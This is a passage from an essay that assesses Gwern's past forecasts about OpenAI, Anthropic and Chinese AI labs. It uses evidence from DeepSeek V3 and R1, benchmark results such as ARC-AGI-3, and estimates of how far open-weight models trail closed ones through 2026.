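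Anthropic's models had moved ahead earlier. Second Thoughts described a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic led in the areas that mattered. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which broke records in software development and was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first restricted it to cybersecurity work. The company filed to go public on 26 October and listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called it the largest public offering in history.

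Gwern's phrase about better value for money also has some support. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI lost around $7 billion in the first quarter alone, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic credits "compute multipliers", its term for technical improvements that let it get more from the same chips. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it describes using 100 units of hardware to train a model that would once have needed 400. Anthropic is praising its own work here, and OpenAI has presumably found improvements too.

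But by the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a par with Anthropic's best generally available model, and many insiders were returning to OpenAI for coding and research. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and suffered frequent outages. OpenAI had contracted for about twice as much future capacity as Anthropic, thanks to deals Altman had pursued aggressively. Gwern had treated OpenAI's money as a way for the company to coast, but here it bought an advantage. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and in October Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1 per cent and on Anthropic's by 0.5 per cent. OpenAI also kept its much larger public following.

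### Two worlds or a third

At the end of 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is clearly ahead. ARC-AGI-3 is a test on which leading models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026, while people could solve all of it. On the test's standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". But with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. The standard setup is the fairer comparison, and Anthropic leads on it, but a gap that depends this much on the setup is weak evidence of which company has the better researchers.

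The picture is similar in mathematics. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing exactly. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in "Has an artificial intelligence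 solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026).

Gwern feared that flawed RLHF might have left OpenAI's models unable to make real scientific breakthroughs, which need creativity and daring, and he asked on Hacker News how OpenAI would know. The OpenAI proof, a new construction for a famous conjecture, would have been strong evidence in 2024 that the models could make such breakthroughs. It came from the generation of models for which he had thought OpenAI might lack ideas.

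Both of his worlds therefore look wrong as he worded them. OpenAI did not keep outpacing everyone, since Anthropic led for some months and earns more. But OpenAI was not dead either. It was slow to see the importance of coding agents, then caught up within about a year. Second Thoughts called the contest "too close to call" and expected the two companies to "play tag", which is close to the middle outcome the Hacker News reader had described. It doubted that Google could keep pace with the two leaders but warned against counting it out, and Gemini 4 has since taken first place on a leading index.

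Gwern could still argue that his second world takes years to become visible, and that OpenAI may yet miss something it can't recover from. That argument can't be refuted, but he had also written that the loss would be irreversible once people noticed it. People noticed in late 2025, and OpenAI recovered. Gwern's judgement of Anthropic was much better. He named it first among the places OpenAI's visionaries would go, in a year when Anthropic's revenue was under $400 million.

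## The claim that Chinese labs would remain followers

Gwern had less evidence about China than about OpenAI or DeepMind, because he does not read Mandarin and Chinese companies kept much of their work private. In 2020 he called Chinese AI "a question mark" and thought people might be overestimating it. By May 2022 he called it "overrated probably". Samples from Chinese models such as CogView2, Pangu and Wudao had mostly not impressed him, and he thought President Xi Jinping was wrecking the country's high-tech economy. But he worried that Chinese research was becoming secret as part of an arms race.

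Gwern also distrusted the Chinese enthusiasm for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. He thought their huge parameter counts impressed only people who did not understand them. He expected to learn within two years how much of that research was worthless, and later added that the answer was "much of it". He doubted that a router, which sends each input to a few sub-networks, was the right mechanism. In a later note he wrote that it was not, because the best models of 2025 combine many small experts with a dense core and barely resemble those of 2021. He did not mention that DeepSeek had published such a design in January 2024, or that its models still use a router. He was probably right about the hype of 2021, but Chinese researchers did much of the work that made MoE models good.

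### The bear case of November 2024

Gwern made his fullest argument in *The State of Chinese AI*, replying to the economist Scott Sumner. Since October 2022 the United States had barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, yet some of these chips were cheap in Chinese wholesale markets. Sumner asked whether the low prices reflected low demand or widespread smuggling. Gwern thought the cause was mostly low demand. He sketched his "extreme bear case" to counter the common fear that China was six months behind and about to overtake the West.

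He first argued that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100s, but scattered in lots of a dozen here and a thousand there. Training a frontier model takes a large, tightly connected cluster that one owner can devote to a single run for at least three months, and smuggling chips in luggage could not supply one. Elon Musk, by contrast, could assemble 100,000 H100s in about a year. Owners of scattered chips could only train small models or run existing ones, so Chinese companies competed on price with similar open models and made almost no profit. They copied what Western labs had already shown to work, such as GPT-4's coding skills and OpenAI's video generator Sora, because copying needed "no leaps of faith".

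Demand was also weak. Gwern granted that models like DeepSeek's were good and very cheap for some purposes, but saw nothing in them to "stir the animal spirits", the confidence that makes people spend and invest. Politics made this worse. Investors could hold founders personally liable for a failed start-up, and nobody wanted to suggest that Xi had got AI wrong or to end up like Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who fell from favour after criticising regulators.

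Gwern concluded that Chinese labs would match any given achievement, but that the leading labs would have advanced further by then, so the Chinese labs would always be "just 6 months behind". He thought this would hold even if the export controls ended. Catching up might also get harder, because the leading model four years later might need a million chips and the output of several nuclear power stations.

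He added that he did not "necessarily believe all this too strongly", because China was far away and he knew no Mandarin. But he promised to keep defending the position until the people warning about China made better arguments, so it is fair to hold him to the main conclusion, though not necessarily to every step of his argument.

### Following by choice

That same month Gwern gave a different explanation in a LessWrong thread, which Larks (2024) reposted almost in full in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited China, he described a scientific culture that avoided daring leaps but excelled at follow-up work once the government set a clear target. According to Gwern, China was not racing at all. People there had a "quiet confidence" that they could catch up a few years after any breakthrough and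 then undercut its inventors, as the Chinese carmaker BYD had done to Tesla.

Gwern aimed the thread at Americans who wanted to race China to AGI. He thought they would probably win, since only America was racing, and asked what they would do next. He argued that their success would show Xi that AGI was possible and prompt him to start a crash programme, leaving America a year or two ahead. America could then sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China or just enjoy the economic growth, but he doubted that the advocates of racing had chosen any of these.

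The commenter 1a3orn objected that Gwern had misreported his source. In the podcast, Hsu had described national plans to build datacentres, chips and power supplies so that China would not fall far behind. Hsu then clarified that the Chinese bureaucracy does pursue obvious breakthroughs, including AI, and that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier.

The correction matters because Gwern's two explanations both account for the lag but imply different responses to a shock. A country that follows by choice can speed up when its leaders change their minds, but one with deep structural problems can't. About two months later, the shock came from a laboratory Gwern had mentioned only as a maker of cheap models.

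### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Willison reported in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that, according to DeepSeek, training took 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $5,576,000, or $2 an hour. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, the previous best open-weight model. Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the export controls.

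*How DeepSeek Did It* describes a single cluster of 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to run that many chip-hours. This weakens the first step of Gwern's argument. He was right that training needs an integrated cluster, but DeepSeek needed one only about a fiftieth the size of Musk's.

DeepSeek saved compute in several ways. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of the chips. It also trained the model to predict more than one token at a time and compressed the data the model keeps in memory about the text so far. Other researchers had already published some of these ideas, but DeepSeek made them work together at scale.

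Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against treating the $5.6 million price of the final training run as the cost of a frontier model. That figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, and some outside estimates put DeepSeek's stock at around 50,000 chips of the same generation.

R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model answered each question several times, and a program checked whether the answers were right. DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the others:

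advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the attempts with positive scores. R1-Zero learned this way to write longer solutions and check its own work, without human examples of reasoning. Its text was hard to read, so DeepSeek gave R1 a few thousand readable examples before the same kind of training. DeepSeek had published the scoring method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

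Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, called R1 the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. R1 trailed o1 on an early version of the ARC reasoning test, scoring 15.8 per cent against 20.5 for o1 at low effort, though it cost about a seventh as much per question. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent that day, a loss of nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that AI developers would need fewer chips.

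R1 fits Gwern's account in one important respect, since OpenAI had shown four months earlier that reasoning models worked. A Chinese engineer, replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, also argued that DeepSeek had followed an established path open to any well-funded team. Willison noted that Amodei himself found R1 "much less interesting" as innovation than V3. But this defence of Gwern doesn't cover V3, which was original engineering from a country where he saw little except copying and price-cutting.

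His remark about animal spirits proved less accurate. In *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quoted the head of a Chinese games studio, who called DeepSeek's work an achievement that "shapes our national destiny". Bank of China announced about $137 billion for AI the same month. Gwern could reply that he was describing the models of November 2024, when even Schneider and colleagues found that China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek. But he had blamed deep structural causes, and one good model should not have changed those.

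Gwern's own theory of OpenAI should have made him more careful. In 2020 he had argued that a small organisation with conviction could beat richer ones without it. Four years later he could see no such will at Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, but those companies were the Chinese equivalents of Google. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence, not capital, which is close to Gwern's complaint about OpenAI's rivals. *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), a post on the forum The Motte, recounts that venture capitalists turned Liang away and that he funded the laboratory himself from his hedge fund. The investors' caution fits what Gwern's bear case implied, but it didn't stop Liang.

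### May 2025: whose research did others imitate?

Gwern ended the essay with questions for readers to ask themselves 6, 12 and 18 months later. The questions for May 2025 were whether they were reading papers in Mandarin or English, and where "the latest and greatest research result everyone is rushing to imitate" had come from.

The papers were in English, but DeepSeek's were too, so the language is weak evidence. R1 was the result people were rushing to imitate. Within days of its release, a Berkeley project called TinyZero reproduced some of R1-Zero's self-checking on a number puzzle, using a small model and about $30 of computing. Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists it along with many other papers from that spring on training models to reason. Meta's Llama 4, released in April, borrowed from V3's design, as *fast-following the Moonshot* points out.

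DeepSeek published a method that Western laboratories followed. OpenAI had kept its own method secret and hidden most of o1's reasoning, so other labs could learn from o1 what was possible but not how to do it. Gwern's claim that Chinese labs would remain followers was wrong in this case, or at best partly right, since a defender could still trace all this back to o1.

The imitation continued after May. Moonshot tried many alternatives to V3's architecture when designing Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and found none that were clearly better. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* credits K2 with disproving doubts that labs without a hedge fund behind them could repeat DeepSeek's success. Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax soon did the same.

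### November 2025: where was the best datacentre?

By the middle of 2025, Musk's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, and no known Chinese training cluster was nearly as large. In May, Recorded Future (2025) found that private investment in American AI companies vastly exceeded that in Chinese ones, although it thought the Chinese government probably spent more than American governments did.

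Gwern was right, but this is only weak evidence for his reasons. The export controls exist to stop China building such a datacentre, so anyone who expected them to work would have given the same answer. His distinctive claim was that Chinese labs would remain followers even if the controls were lifted. A partial test of that began in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100. Chinese authorities reportedly wanted buyers to explain why domestic chips were not good enough. This fits Gwern's view that US restrictions were not the only obstacle, though it could equally reflect a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers.

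### May 2026: were people using Chinese models for their hardest work?

The last question was whether readers were using a Chinese model for their most demanding tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. They were not. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Willison summed up DeepSeek's V4 preview, released on 24 April, as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who follows open models closely and likes them, still paid for the best closed model and said open ones were in "perpetual catch-up".

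However, Gwern's test was so strict that it was very unlikely to prove him wrong. Even a Chinese model slightly better than the best American one would have failed it. He was testing the hawks' prediction that China would leapfrog the West, and that prediction did fail. But he also forecast that China would stay about six months behind and might find each step harder, and checking that forecast requires measuring the gap.

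Estimates of the gap vary. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model first matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By this method, V3 was 9.8 months behind and V4 Pro was 2.2. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. One commenter placed V4 Pro about five months behind Google's and Anthropic's models of November 2025.

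Gwern's estimate of a six-month lag was about right or slightly too long on the public tests, but if anything too short on the private ones. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

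| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 |

R1's 130-day lag is exactly the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview and the release of R1. These figures show no sign that catching up has become harder for Chinese laboratories, even though the cost of frontier models rose enormously over the same period. But the lag at release understates how far behind they usually are, because the gap grows by a day every day until their next model arrives. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka also cautions that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier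 with models they kept private.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than any earlier Chinese model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it on 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). This closely matches Gwern's description of a Chinese lab drawing nearly level just as the frontier moves on.

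Agent Arena comes closer to addressing his question about demanding tasks, because it ranks models by how well they do in real users' long working sessions, using signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, for the Chinese technology site ITHome, that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models there but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. But it scored 65.7 per cent on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Opus 5.5, so a model can score level with a rival on a benchmark and still rank well down the list in use.

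Most of these comparisons use open-weight models to represent Chinese ones, which is not quite accurate. According to *fast-following the Moonshot*, ByteDance had adopted DeepSeek's methods by the summer of 2025 but, unlike its main Chinese competitors, kept its best models closed. If China's strongest model is closed, China is nearer the frontier than Raschka's figures suggest.

### How much of the catching up is copying?

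Gwern had written that Chinese companies were "borrowing or cheating on others' model capabilities". The usual method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this soon after R1 came out. But distillation can't explain much of V3's efficiency, which came from its design. Nobody outside OpenAI could copy o1's full reasoning either, because the company did not show it.

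Anthropic made a larger allegation in 2026. According to Gwern's summary in his directory, "Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks" accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million conversations with Anthropic's models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and favours tighter export controls, but its accusation is specific and supports Gwern's description better than anything available in 2024.

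Distillation would also help explain why the lag is so steady. A lab can't distill a competitor's model until it is available, so a lab that depends on distillation will stay some months behind however skilled it becomes. How much the Chinese labs depend on it is unknown. Distillation isn't unique to China. A Chinese Academy of Sciences study that Geopolitechs mentions found high levels of it in most leading models, open and closed, other than Claude and Gemini.

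### The LessWrong critique

In 2025 a LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accused the forum's prominent voices of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It quoted people such as Connor Leahy, who had seen "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. When a commenter recalled that Gwern had often pointed out how little AI research came from China, the critic replied that Gwern was wrong and asked Gwern directly what would change his mind.

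Garrison Lovely, a journalist whom the post had also criticised, gave the best answer. He thought Gwern's description of a culture that avoids daring leaps but excels at follow-up still held up, because V3 and R1 had not advanced what the best models could do, though they had perhaps advanced what models could do for the money. Gwern's claim that China had no interest in an AI race held up less well. Lovely still saw no proof that the Chinese state was racing to AGI, and said he would look for something dramatic, such as the government gathering much of the country's compute into one project. But he believed DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested.

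The critic thought this was quibbling over the word "race", since China had "obviously caught up". China had not caught up in 2025 and has not since, based on the evidence above. Another commenter asked whether anyone had said that China could not fast-follow, and Gwern had not. The critic had a better point about tone. Readers who took the bear case at face value would have expected nothing like V3 from China within two months, and Gwern had invited them to ask whether later events surprised them.

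*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* has no visible reply from Gwern. He has not added a note about DeepSeek to the 2024 essay, and he does not seem to have published a verdict on the company beyond his January 2025 comment, which treated it as one of those chasing OpenAI. His DeepSeek directory is mostly a reading list, with both enthusiastic and dismissive titles. It also includes a 2026 experiment in which he asked five models to brainstorm ideas for a comic, and Claude won.
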